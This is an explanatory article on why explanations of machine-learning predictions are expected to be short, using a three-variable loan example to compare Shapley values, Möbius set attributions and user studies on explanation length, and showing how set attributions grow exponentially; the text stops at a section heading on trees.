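# Parsimony in Explanations of Machine-Learning Models, and Why Attributions to Sets of Variables Scale Badly

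## What is an explanation of a prediction, and when is it parsimonious?

A machine-learning model takes a list of input values and returns an output. A bank's model, for example, might take an applicant's income and debts and return a credit score. Engineers fit such models to past data instead of writing the rules by hand, and the resulting model is often so large that nobody can tell by reading it why a particular input led to its output. The field of explainable AI tries to explain these outputs. One of its standard products is the *local* explanation, which relates a single prediction to the values of the input variables (many papers call them "features"). A *global* explanation covers the model's behaviour over a whole dataset.

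People usually want a local explanation to be parsimonious, meaning that it has few enough elements for a person to read and use. Parsimony is harder to achieve when variables interact. If low debt raises a credit score only for applicants who also have a guarantor, an accurate explanation has to mention the pair. With d variables, there are 2^d sets, any of which might matter in this way.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. People need a second, simpler model, which Lundberg and Lee called the explanation model, only when the original is too complicated to read. Their own version, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), gives each variable one number and has become one of the most popular tools in the field.

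### Removing a variable

The obvious way to tell whether a variable mattered is to remove it and see what changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 published methods that do this in some form, including SHAP, and traced the reasoning to John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", which compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance.

The catch is that most models cannot run with a gap in the input. A model fitted to ten columns of data needs ten values. So "removing" a variable in practice means putting something else in its place, and there are several candidates for the something else:

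- **A baseline.** The analyst picks one reference input (all zeros, the average case, a grey image) and copies the missing values from it.
- **The marginal distribution.** The analyst draws the missing values from the dataset, paying no attention to the values that remain, and averages the model's outputs over many draws.
- **The conditional distribution.** The same, except that the draws come only from cases that agree with the values that remain.

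*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions (2023)* treats all three as averages over some distribution of the missing values, with a baseline being a distribution that has a single point. Covert and colleagues list other methods that blur part of a picture, fill in missing values with the output of a generative model, or train a separate model for every subset of variables.

The choice between marginal and conditional averaging can change the explanation. Suppose that nearly every applicant with a guarantor also has low debt. Marginal averaging will then run the model on many applicants with a guarantor and high debt, a combination that rarely appears in the data, and the model's outputs for them may mean very little. Conditional averaging avoids those cases, but it can give a score to a variable that the model ignores, because knowing whether an applicant has a guarantor now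 carries information about their debt. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that the two approaches agree only when the variables are mutually independent.

Researchers have not settled which version is right. Covert and colleagues argue that only the conditional version is consistent with the axioms of probability. Lundberg and Lee also define SHAP with the conditional version, but it is hard to estimate, so in practice they assume that the variables are independent. Under that assumption, the conditional version becomes the marginal version, which is also the default in the SHAP software.

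Whichever convention the analyst picks, it yields a number for every set of variables. Write f for the model, x for the input under study and S for a set of variables. Then **v(S)** is the model's output when only the variables in S have their actual values and the convention fills in the rest, measured from the baseline. With a single reference input b, that comes to

v(S) = f(x on S, b elsewhere) − f(b)

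so v of the empty set is 0, and v of the full set is the prediction minus the baseline. The function v is the *value function*. The name comes from cooperative game theory, where S is a coalition of players and v(S) is what the coalition can earn without the others.

### A loan with three variables

For example, a lender's model might score applicants on three yes-or-no variables: steady income (A), low debt (B) and a guarantor (C). It gives 10 points for steady income, 20 more if low debt and a guarantor are both present, and another 30 if all three are present. The baseline applicant has none and scores 0. The applicant whose score we want to explain has all three and scores 60. Removing a variable here means switching it from "yes" to "no".

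| Variables present (S) | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 10 |
| B | 0 |
| C | 0 |
| A, B | 10 |
| A, C | 10 |
| B, C | 20 |
| A, B, C | 60 |

Low debt is worth nothing without the guarantor, and the guarantor is worth nothing without low debt.

For a model this small, the scoring rule is the explanation. With a real model, the analyst has no such rule and can only look up rows of the table, which has one row per subset. Covert and colleagues conclude that some summary is unavoidable, and that methods typically offer either scores or one influential subset. In *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024) put the scores in a common format, where an explanation is a list of pairs, each a set of variables and a number. The list gives a score per variable, as in SHAP, if every set in it has one member, and a score per set if it covers all the subsets.

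For the 60 points, the available forms look like this.

*One score per variable.* Steady income 20, low debt 20, guarantor 20.

*One score per set.* Steady income 10; low debt with guarantor 20; all three together 30; every other set 0. (These are the Möbius coefficients of the table: each is the part of a set's joint effect that its smaller subsets do not account for.)

An explanation that gives *one named set* needs a decision to explain, so suppose the lender approves anyone with 20 points or more. Then the explanation is "low debt and a guarantor", because those two facts secure approval whatever the applicant's income.

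All of these are true of the same table, but each on its own would give a reader a rather different picture of the lender. The named set also depends on the cut-off, and at 50 points it would have to include all three variables.

### Where the 20 comes from

The scoring rule itself nowhere gives 20 points for steady income. The number is a *Shapley value*, after Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a way to divide the earnings of a group among its members. For a variable i out of d variables,

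φ(i) = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The bracket on the right is the *marginal contribution* of i, the change in v when i joins S. The factorials are weights. Imagine adding the variables one at a time in random order: the weight of S is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore i's marginal contribution averaged over all the orders in which the variables could arrive.

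For steady income there are four sets to go through.

| Variables already present | Weight | Marginal contribution of A | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 3⅓ |
| B | 1/6 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 1⅔ |
| C | 1/6 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 1⅔ |
| B, C | 1/3 | 60 − 20 = 40 | 13⅓ |
| | | **Total** | **20** |

Steady income's score can also be calculated by averaging what it adds across the six possible orders. It adds 40 in the two orders where it comes last and 10 in the other four, so its score is (2 × 40 + 4 × 10) / 6 = 20, even though it doesn't add exactly 20 in any order. Low debt and guarantor are interchangeable in the table, so they split the remaining 40 points equally.

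That shortcut relies on two of the properties that make the Shapley value attractive. Shapley proved that his formula is the only rule under which the scores add up to v of the full set, interchangeable players get equal scores, a player who never changes v gets zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the scores for each. This uniqueness is a good part of SHAP's appeal.

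But the proof takes v as given, and v depends on the removal convention. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two variables, both equal to 1. Each variable gets a half if the baseline is (0, 0), but the second gets everything if the baseline is (1, 0). The same thing happens in the loan example if the bank deals only with salaried people and takes as its baseline an applicant who has steady income and nothing else. That baseline scores 10, which leaves 50 points to explain. The model and the applicant being explained are the same as before, but the Shapley values are now 0 for income and 25 each for low debt and the guarantor.

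### Counting the parts

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations by computation. It sorts the metrics into 41 groups and matches these with seven desiderata. One of these is parsimony, which means that an explanation should be as brief and concise as possible so that people can understand it easily and quickly. The review acknowledges that brevity is a proxy for understanding. A program can measure an explanation's length, but only a study with human participants can show whether people understand it.

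How to measure an explanation's length depends on what it consists of. The review's online catalogue, hosted by the German research centre DFKI, collects the methods in use. For scores, one can count those that are not zero or that exceed some threshold, or compute the entropy, which is low when a few scores hold most of the total. For rules, researchers count the rules or the conditions in each rule. For decision trees, they measure the depth or count the nodes, and for text they count the words. If an explanation uses concepts (recognisable properties such as "striped", rather than individual pixels), one can count the concepts, though few papers do, according to the catalogue. Some researchers measure the file size in bytes, on the theory that sparse explanations compress well.

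These measures can disagree, as they do on the loan example. The single-variable and set explanations tie on the number of non-zero scores, with three each. Counting mentions of variable names makes the single-variable explanation more parsimonious, with three mentions against six. By entropy, the set explanation is more parsimonious, because its scores of 10, 20 and 30 are slightly more concentrated (1.46 bits) than the three equal scores of the single variables (1.58 bits, the maximum for three scores).

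This matters little with three variables, but it quickly becomes important as their number grows. Xu and colleagues explain a single prediction of demand for rental bikes from ten variables, for which SHAP needs at most ten numbers. NSHAP, a method that scores every subset of the variables, produces 751 non-zero values out of a possible 1,024. Whichever metric we choose for parsimony, only SHAP's explanation is short enough for a person to read.

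Dembinsky and colleagues found that few of the metrics have a clear threshold for a good result, so in practice we can use them to tell whether one explanation is shorter than another, but not whether either is short enough. Whether an explanation is short enough depends on who is reading it and for what purpose. Parsimony is also very easy to achieve if it is the only criterion, since an explanation with no content gets a perfect score.

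### Completeness and the sum property

Parsimony trades off against completeness, which is how much of what determines the model's output the explanation accounts for. Dembinsky and colleagues use the word in this sense, and give the example of a heatmap that correctly highlights one relevant part of an image but leaves out others. They combine completeness with correctness under the heading of fidelity because, they argue, an explanation with key variables missing ends up misrepresenting the model anyway. That is reasonable for classifying metrics, but keeping completeness separate is more useful for deciding how short an explanation can be, because shortening an explanation makes it less complete.

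The literature on scores already uses "completeness" for a different condition, that the scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline. Sarpong and Commey also list the names efficiency, local accuracy and summation-to-delta for this condition. "Sum property" is a plainer name that doesn't imply more than the condition guarantees.

The sum property is a weak condition. Scores of 20, 20 and 20 have it, and so do 60, 0 and 0, or any other three numbers with the right total. Nor does it say anything about smaller sets. The Shapley values for low debt and the guarantor add up to 40, but an applicant with just those two gets 20 points from the lender. (A lender that gave a flat 20 points for each fact would produce exactly the same three scores.)

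An explanation can be complete for its purpose without having the sum property. "Low debt and a guarantor" contains no numbers to add up. It fully accounts for an approval at 20 points, but not for the other 40 points.

The scores per set have the sum property, since 10 + 20 + 30 = 60. They are also complete in the other sense, because a reader can rebuild all of v from them. The value in any row of the table is the sum of the scores of all the sets contained in that row's set. For steady income and low debt, that is 10 + 0 + 0 = 10. With three variables this takes seven scores, four of which happen to be zero here.

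## Why are explanations expected to be short?

The seven set scores for the loan leave nothing out, so anyone who wants a shorter explanation needs a reason. Writers on explainable AI tend to cite how people ordinarily explain things to each other, the limits of human memory, the law, or experiments in which people use explanations of different lengths.

How good these reasons are depends on what a short explanation is meant to do for its reader. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) calls one model more *comprehensible* than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more *plausible* if people are more likely to accept it. A model that always predicts the most common outcome is very easy to apply, but few people would accept it as an explanation. Neither property guarantees that the reader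 will make better decisions. Evidence that people like short explanations therefore doesn't show that they understand them or decide better with them.

### Naming one or two causes

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Tim Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. One of his main findings is that people rarely, if ever, expect to hear the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes and treat those as the explanation. The psychologist Denis Hilton thinks they do this because the full causal story is often too big to take in. His example is a vignette about a Mr Jones who dies in a car crash, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote for an experiment. The vignette is only a few paragraphs long, but its causal chain has over 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the accident.

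When people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened *rather than* something else. That alternative, which Miller calls the foil, determines which causes are worth mentioning. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that to explain why P rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. The explanation therefore leaves out whatever the two cases share.

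This makes the loan explanation much shorter. Suppose the applicant with 60 points asks why she scored higher than her brother, who scored 10. He also has a steady income and a guarantor, but his debt is high. They differ only in debt, so "low debt" is the whole answer and accounts for the 50-point difference. If she compares herself with a neighbour who has low debt and a guarantor but no steady income, the answer is "steady income", worth 40 points. Both answers are exact, and they are short because the questions are narrow. *Explainable AI* (2017) takes the same point from Lipton, that an explainer can answer a contrastive question completely without knowing all the causes of the event.

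This is probably philosophy's best argument for brevity, and Watson and colleagues go further, claiming that an explanation's failure to list every subset is not a defect. But the argument supports a short explanation only when the foil differs from the case in few variables. An applicant who compares herself with the baseline applicant differs from him in all three, so all seven sets are relevant again. Someone who asks "why did I get this score?" hasn't named a foil, and Miller suggests that the explainer can then supply a stereotypical case for comparison. Picking a baseline for SHAP is much the same, although the method doesn't guarantee that the analyst's baseline is the comparison the reader had in mind.

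Contrast also affects how we should read the finding about one or two causes. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), people prefer contrastive explanations for reasons beyond avoiding complicated ones. If that's right, people who name a single cause are mainly trying to answer the question, and their explanations are short as a result.

Another difficulty with copying everyday explanations is that they leave out what listeners already know. People say the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded because of faulty seals and don't mention the oxygen in the atmosphere, although the explosion needed both. A loan applicant has no comparable background knowledge of the lender's model. If the lender tells her only that low debt helped, she can't infer that it helped because she also has a guarantor. She could ask a follow-up question in a conversation, but she can't when she gets the explanation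 in a printed notice.

### Simple causes and short reports

Psychologists have also tested whether people prefer simple explanations. In one experiment that Miller describes, Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall told participants about Cheryl, who has gained weight, feels tired and is nauseous. Participants preferred the explanation that she is pregnant, which would account for all three symptoms, to the explanation that she has stopped exercising, has mononucleosis and has caught a stomach virus.

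Tania Lombrozo noticed that the participants may simply have chosen the more probable explanation. If all four conditions are about equally common, having three of them at once is much less likely than having one. So she ran a similar experiment with a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several, and in some versions she told participants how common each disease was, with numbers that made the combination more likely. Participants still leaned towards the single disease, though less strongly, and chose the combination only when it was considerably more likely. The bias shrank again when she gave them the joint probability instead of leaving them to work it out.

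These experiments are about which of several possible causes to believe when the true one is unknown. Explaining a model is often a different problem. Anyone with the loan table knows exactly what the lender's model does for every combination of the three variables, so the remaining question is how much of that to report. We can't infer from a preference for one disease over three whether to report one fact or three when all three are true.

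If anything, Lombrozo's result is a reason to be careful with short explanations. Her participants leaned towards the simpler explanation even when the other was more probable. A reader with the same bias might accept "it was your income" over a longer and more accurate account of the same score.

People don't always prefer a single cause. Miller also describes a study by Leddo and colleagues in which participants rated explanations of why Fred went to a restaurant. They rated "Fred was hungry" as more likely than "Fred had money in his pocket", and the two together as more likely still, although two causes can't be more probable together than either is alone. For actions that failed, participants preferred a single cause.

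### Seven items, or four

The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory at once. In 2001, Nelson Cowan reviewed the later evidence and put the figure nearer four. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) mentions Miller's paper as a reason to think that explanations should respect some kind of capacity limit.

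Applying either number to the count of scores would be very restrictive. A model with three variables has seven sets to score, which already reaches George Miller's limit.

But the limit applies to what people can keep in mind without looking. Readers of a written explanation can go back to earlier lines, so research on working memory does not imply that the explanation should have at most seven items, just as it does not imply that a railway timetable should list at most seven trains.

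It is also unclear what counts as an item. Lage and colleagues give the example of CIAFBINSA, which is easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Psychologists call such units chunks. "Low debt with a guarantor" might be one chunk for a loan officer who sees the combination every day and two for an applicant who has never thought about it. So even with a firm limit of four chunks, we could not work out how many variables an explanation may mention.

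Memory should matter more when a reader has to combine several entries in her head, or wants to apply the explanation to a later case without having it in front of her.

### What the law asks for

Credit regulators have given a figure for the length of an explanation. In the United States, Regulation B entitles rejected credit applicants to the specific reasons. The regulation doesn't set the number of reasons, but its official commentary has long advised that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The commentary gives no data to support that figure. Four isn't a cap, because under the same commentary a lender that uses a credit-scoring system must disclose every factor that was a principal reason for the refusal.

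European law requires explanations to be concise but sets no numerical limit. Article 12 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to inform people about the use of their data in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, and Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice considered what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation would satisfy her right to an explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she could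 understand which of her data it had used and how. The court added that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to the kind of explanation recommended in Lipton's account.

So companies bound by the law have a reason to keep explanations short. The reason is weaker for everyone else, because a regulator can require short explanations without showing that people understand them better.

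A short list also doesn't guarantee that the reader learns what she needs to know. Suppose an applicant to our lender has a steady income but high debt and no guarantor. She scores 10, and the cut-off is 20. The lender gives two reasons, "high debt" and "no guarantor", which is well within the recommended four. She pays off her debt, applies again and scores 10 again, because low debt adds nothing to her score without a guarantor. A statement of what would have changed the result, as the European court suggested, would have had to name paying off the debt and finding a guarantor together.

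### What readers understand

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested the effect of length in four preregistered experiments with a total of 3,800 participants. Participants recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one that used eight. Half of each group could see the model's coefficients ("clear") and half could not ("black box"). Everyone saw the same apartments, with all eight facts about each, and the same predicted prices, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

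The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. Participants with a model guessed each prediction before seeing it. Those with the clear two-feature model guessed more accurately than everyone else. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. In both experiments, people with the clear eight-feature model guessed least accurately, even less so than people who couldn't see inside the model, though the researchers only looked for this after the fact.

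A pilot for the third experiment somewhat supports the memory argument. Participants estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction, then revised their estimate. People with the clear two-feature model made first estimates that were closer to the prediction. The researchers suspect that these participants had learned the two coefficients from earlier apartments ($350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot) and were applying them, since two numbers are few enough to remember.

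It is less clear what this shows about explanations of complicated models. A short description of the two-feature model was complete because the model used only two features and was linear, so a bathroom added the same amount to the prediction for every apartment and there were no interactions to report. When a model depends on combinations of variables, an explanation can only be shortened by leaving out true information about the model.

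Lage and colleagues came closer to that case. Their explanations were *decision sets*, lists of if-then rules that combine conditions with "and" and "or". To stop participants from using what they already knew, the researchers made the rules about aliens. In one version the rules determined which foods an alien liked, and in the other which medicines would suit it. Participants used the rules to predict the system's recommendation, check a given recommendation, or say whether changing one input would change the recommendation.

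The researchers varied length (2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each line's output), the number of new concepts, and how often the same conditions recurred. They recruited 900 people and kept 367, mostly because the others failed the practice questions. Their regression estimates for response time, among people who answered correctly, look like this:

| Addition to the explanation | Extra seconds, medicines | Extra seconds, foods |
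|---|---|---|
| one more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| one more term in each output | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| one more concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| one more repetition of the conditions | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Readers therefore took eight to ten seconds longer with 10 lines than with 2, and they also rated the longer explanations as harder to use. The effect of concepts was clearly significant in both versions, but the effect of repetition was not significant in either. In the paper's text, length is reported as significant only for the foods, but the p-values in its table show significance for the medicines instead. The estimated effect of length has the same direction in both versions.

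None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, which fits the idea that limits on recall matter little while readers can see the page. The finding has two weaknesses. The researchers excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, which probably removed the people most likely to struggle with a long explanation. They also told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they suspect that any difficulty therefore made participants slower instead of less accurate.

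Defining concepts slowed participants down, which is more surprising because it seems natural to name a combination of conditions that occurs in several rules. For the loan, we might define a "secure borrower" as someone with low debt and a guarantor. Participants took about 13 seconds longer for the medicines and 8 for the foods when the researchers named the combination than when they spelled it out inside the rules. Perhaps the CIA and the FBI make good chunks because readers already know them, whereas a reader has to learn what a "secure borrower" is before the term saves her any effort.

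The kind of question participants answered mattered at least as much as the length of the explanation. In the length experiment, they took 14 to 21 seconds longer to work out whether a change to the input would alter the verdict than to predict the recommendation, and they made more mistakes. A refused applicant may therefore struggle to work out what would have changed the decision from even a short set of rules, which is a reason to tell her directly.

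In 2013, Kulesza and colleagues studied the effects of leaving things out of an explanation, in a qualitative study of a system that recommended songs. They varied how complete and how *sound* (correct) the explanations were, then tested participants' understanding by asking why the system had recommended particular songs. According to Miller, explanations that were both sound and complete produced the best understanding but took some effort, and completeness helped more than soundness did. Explanations that were complete but partly wrong improved understanding and seemed worth the effort, though participants trusted them less. Participants liked sound but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification when given them.

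This complicates the case for brevity, because shortening a correct explanation normally leaves it sound but incomplete. Kulesza and colleagues did recommend that explanations should not overwhelm people, as well as being sound and complete, but Miller points out that the first recommendation conflicts with the other two.

### What readers prefer

In 2000 Pazzani complained that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite him with approval. They tested plausibility rather than comprehensibility, and did not find the preference for short rules that much of machine learning assumes.

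Researchers used learning algorithms to generate 158 pairs of rules about mushrooms, traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, and films. Each pair had a shorter and a longer rule that covered about the same number of cases. A mushroom rule, for example, might classify a mushroom as poisonous if it has a white veil and a silky stalk. Crowdsourcing workers chose the more plausible rule in a pair and rated how strongly they preferred it. The project as a whole collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people and found no evidence of a preference for shorter rules. In two of the four domains, people preferred the longer ones.

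The researchers chose topics that laypeople could follow but not judge reliably, so participants had to rely on how convincing a rule sounded. Fürnkranz and colleagues connect the result with the conjunction fallacy, the same tendency that made "hungry and had money" seem more likely than "hungry". In the loan example, "steady income, low debt and a guarantor" might sound like a better reason for approval than "low debt and a guarantor", even though income makes no difference to this approval at a cut-off of 20 points.

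This doesn't contradict Lombrozo's result, because her participants chose between rival diagnoses, while these participants compared two rules that covered about the same number of cases. But a designer can't assume that readers will prefer the shorter explanation.

### What helps readers decide

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected people to follow the clear two-feature model more closely than the black-box model with eight features. Following it closely would have been sensible for ordinary apartments, since the models predicted prices better than the participants did. But they found no significant difference in how closely people followed the two models. In the first experiment, people said they had slightly more confidence in the clear two-feature model, but they didn't follow it more closely. The third experiment, with 1,000 participants, instead measured how far people moved from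 their own first estimate towards the model's, and again found no significant difference.

The researchers also tested whether people would notice when the model was badly wrong. Both models gave bathrooms a large weight, so they overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The number of features didn't seem to have a strong effect, and the researchers dropped the eight-feature models from their last experiment.

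They suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants had priced every apartment before they knew there would be a model, and the difference disappeared. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested the idea more directly by warning some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The clear model again made people worse at correcting the mistake if they hadn't been warned, but there was no significant difference among those who had.

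Shorter explanations would not necessarily solve the problem, even though the researchers attribute it to information overload. Everyone in the fourth experiment had a two-feature model, and the coefficients still did harm, although an explanation of a price can hardly be much shorter than that. A warning about the apartment did help, and it gave people more to read.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, gave 796 participants a different decision. Participants saw explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices and judged which would be more accurate in practice. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. Both were tested on New York, so the first was the right answer. Each explanation was a bar chart of the most important features, with 1 to 19 bars. Some participants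 saw random numbers as a placebo.

The researchers found no evidence that the number of features affected people's ability to pick the better model (an estimated effect of 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06). They say this calls into question how far the apartment results generalise. But the two findings are compatible, because someone who predicts a model's output well may still misjudge its accuracy. The null result is also weaker than it looks, because the explanations helped little at any length, which left little benefit for extra features to reduce. Participants chose correctly 61.6% of the time with SHAP scores and 54.8% of the time with random numbers.

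More recent user studies have mostly varied the kind of explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) comes close to testing length, because it presents the same feature importances as coloured highlighting, a bar chart and a longer text. But the text differs from the chart in much more than length, so comparing the three formats can't isolate the effect of length.

Long prose explanations may encourage misplaced trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people often believe plausible long-form explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. Lage and colleagues mention a similar result from medicine, where overly detailed explanations from a decision-support system increased doctors' trust and made them rely on it too much, while short explanations, or none, avoided the over-reliance but reduced trust. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive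 and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on the AI more, largely when it was wrong, and their decisions were no more accurate overall. That study varied how persuasive the explanations were, so it doesn't show whether shorter ones would have done less harm.

An explanation can be useful even when people find it less understandable. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports an experiment in which 288 participants accepted or rejected eight loan applications with different kinds of help from an AI system. Explanations that listed features did not make participants more accurate than the other kinds of help did. Participants found counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the outcome, less understandable, but these explanations reduced their mental effort and led them to rely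 on the AI more, particularly when it was right.

Designers may not have to choose a single length. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them, which would keep the initial display short. They hadn't tested this, but a later finding suggests that people would use the extra material. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) could open the documents on which an AI system had based its advice, and they overwhelmingly named those documents as their most useful source of information, whether or not they also had an explanation.

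## How fast does the number of set attributions grow?

A lender that shows applicants a short explanation first, and more on request, has to decide how much more to provide. With three variables it can provide all seven set attributions, but with 20 variables there are more than a million, which is too many for an applicant to read.

A set either includes or excludes each variable, so d variables have 2^d subsets, including the empty one. Each new variable doubles the total, because every existing set can be left as it is or extended with the new variable.

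| Variables | Pairs | Sets of one to three variables | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 45 | 175 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,350 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 435 | 4,525 | 1,073,741,824 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 166,750 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

A reader who spent one second on each non-empty set of variables would need 17 minutes for 10 variables, 12 days for 20 and 34 years for 30. Including only sets of three or fewer variables makes the list much shorter, but the list for 100 variables would still take 46 hours to read. This limit also leaves out almost all the sets, since with 20 variables only about one set in 780 has three or fewer members and almost three quarters have between 8 and 12.

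### Möbius coefficients

The set scores of 10, 20 and 30 for the loan are *Möbius coefficients*, so each counts only what a set adds beyond its smaller subsets. For any set S, the formula is

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself. The sign is plus if T lacks an even number of S's members and minus if it lacks an odd number. Economists call the same quantity the Harsanyi dividend, after John Harsanyi.

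For the loan, with A for steady income, B for low debt and C for a guarantor:

- m(A) = 10 − 0 = 10
- m(AB) = 10 − 10 − 0 + 0 = 0
- m(BC) = 20 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 20
- m(ABC) = 60 − 10 − 10 − 20 + 10 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 30

The other three, m(B), m(C) and m(AC), are 0. The last line adds 10 back because subtracting both v(AB) and v(AC) removes the 10 points for income twice.

The coefficient for all three variables can also be read using a definition from Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020). *High Dimensional Model Explanations* presents an explanation that gives a number to every subset, and defines the joint effect of a set when some other variables are already present. For an applicant without steady income, low debt and a guarantor have a joint effect of 20 points. For an applicant with steady income, their joint effect is 60 − 10 − 10 + 10 = 50 points. The difference, 30, is m(ABC). An interaction of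 order three is therefore the amount by which a third variable changes the interaction between the other two.

Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*, give the example of a network that reads "It is raining cats and dogs!" The network may have a large coefficient for the set *raining, cats, and, dogs*, which pushes its output towards "heavy rain". Masking any one of the four words removes the effect.

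### Can the full list be shortened?

Equivalently, m(S) is v(S) minus the coefficients of all the smaller subsets of S. If we start with single variables and work up to larger sets, each row of the table gives us one new coefficient. Adding the coefficients back up recovers the rows, as it did for the loan, so the full list of coefficients and v determine each other. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) prove a general version of this for whole functions, in which every way of splitting a model into a sum of terms, one per set of variables, corresponds to exactly one value function.

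Nothing shorter will do for an arbitrary v. Apart from v(∅) = 0, the rows are free. A lender could write any numbers it liked in the other 2^d − 1 rows and use the table as its model, and someone who knew all the rows but one would have no way to work out the last. If we tried to summarise such tables with fewer than 2^d − 1 numbers, using any formula that varies continuously with the entries, some pair of different tables would get the same summary. (One could interleave the digits of several numbers to make a single very long number, but nobody would find it quicker to read.)

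The same goes for plain approvals and refusals. Three yes-or-no variables allow 2^8 = 256 approval policies, and six allow 2^64, or about 18 quintillion. A description that distinguishes each policy from all the others needs about one yes or no per row.

Real models are not arbitrary. The loan example needs three non-zero coefficients out of seven. If only K coefficients are non-zero, an algorithm in *Learning to Understand* (2024) can find them, under certain assumptions, with a number of model runs proportional to K times the number of variables.

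But a simple model can also have a very long list. Suppose a lender gives 1 point to anyone who can offer at least one of ten kinds of collateral. For an applicant who has all ten, all 1,023 Möbius coefficients are non-zero: +1 for each single kind, −1 for each pair, +1 for each set of three, and so on. The list is long because each coefficient belongs to an "and" term, and it takes many "and" terms to express this "or". Chen and Lou's group therefore also allows "or" terms. This can shorten the list, but a model then has more than one correct list. For example, the group describes one small function of five variables either with three "and" terms and one "or" term or with six "and" terms.

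So the number of non-zero coefficients partly measures how well the model suits the vocabulary of the explanation.

### Querying, computing and reading

Calling all of this "exponential" lumps together three kinds of work. The analyst has to run the model to fill in the rows of v, a computer has to turn the rows into attributions, and somebody has to read the result.

If a model has 20 variables and takes a millisecond per run, filling in the table takes 17 minutes with a single baseline, or 12 days if the analyst averages each row over 1,000 cases from the dataset. Applying the Möbius formula to each set separately would mean adding up about 3.5 billion terms. A faster method goes through the variables one at a time and, from each row that contains the variable, subtracts the row that differs only in lacking it. This takes about ten million subtractions, which a laptop can do in less than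 a second. Reading the resulting list nonstop, at a second per entry, would take 12 days.

Some removal conventions make the queries require much more computation. In *Coalitional Strategies for Efficient Individual Prediction Explanation*, Ferrettini, Escriva and colleagues (2021) say that their "complete" method takes 2^n times as much computation as training the model, for n variables. They call this impractical and use the method only as a standard for checking faster ones, such as a version that ignores groups above a chosen size.

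Exact Shapley values need the same full table, although they produce a much shorter list. With 20 variables, each of the 20 scores averages 524,288 marginal contributions. With 100 variables, calculating exact Shapley values directly from the formula would take about 10^30 queries, which is infeasible, and would give the reader 100 numbers. A Möbius list truncated at order three is feasible to compute because it needs only the rows for sets of up to three variables. It takes 166,751 queries but gives the reader 166,750 numbers, which is more than anyone wants to read.

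In practice, analysts estimate Shapley values. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) surveys 24 algorithms, divided into those that work for any model and those that exploit the structure of a particular type. One method that works for any model averages the marginal contributions over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. A thousand random orders of 100 variables need about 100,000 values of v instead of 10^30, but sampling adds some random error to every score.

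### Why trees are easier

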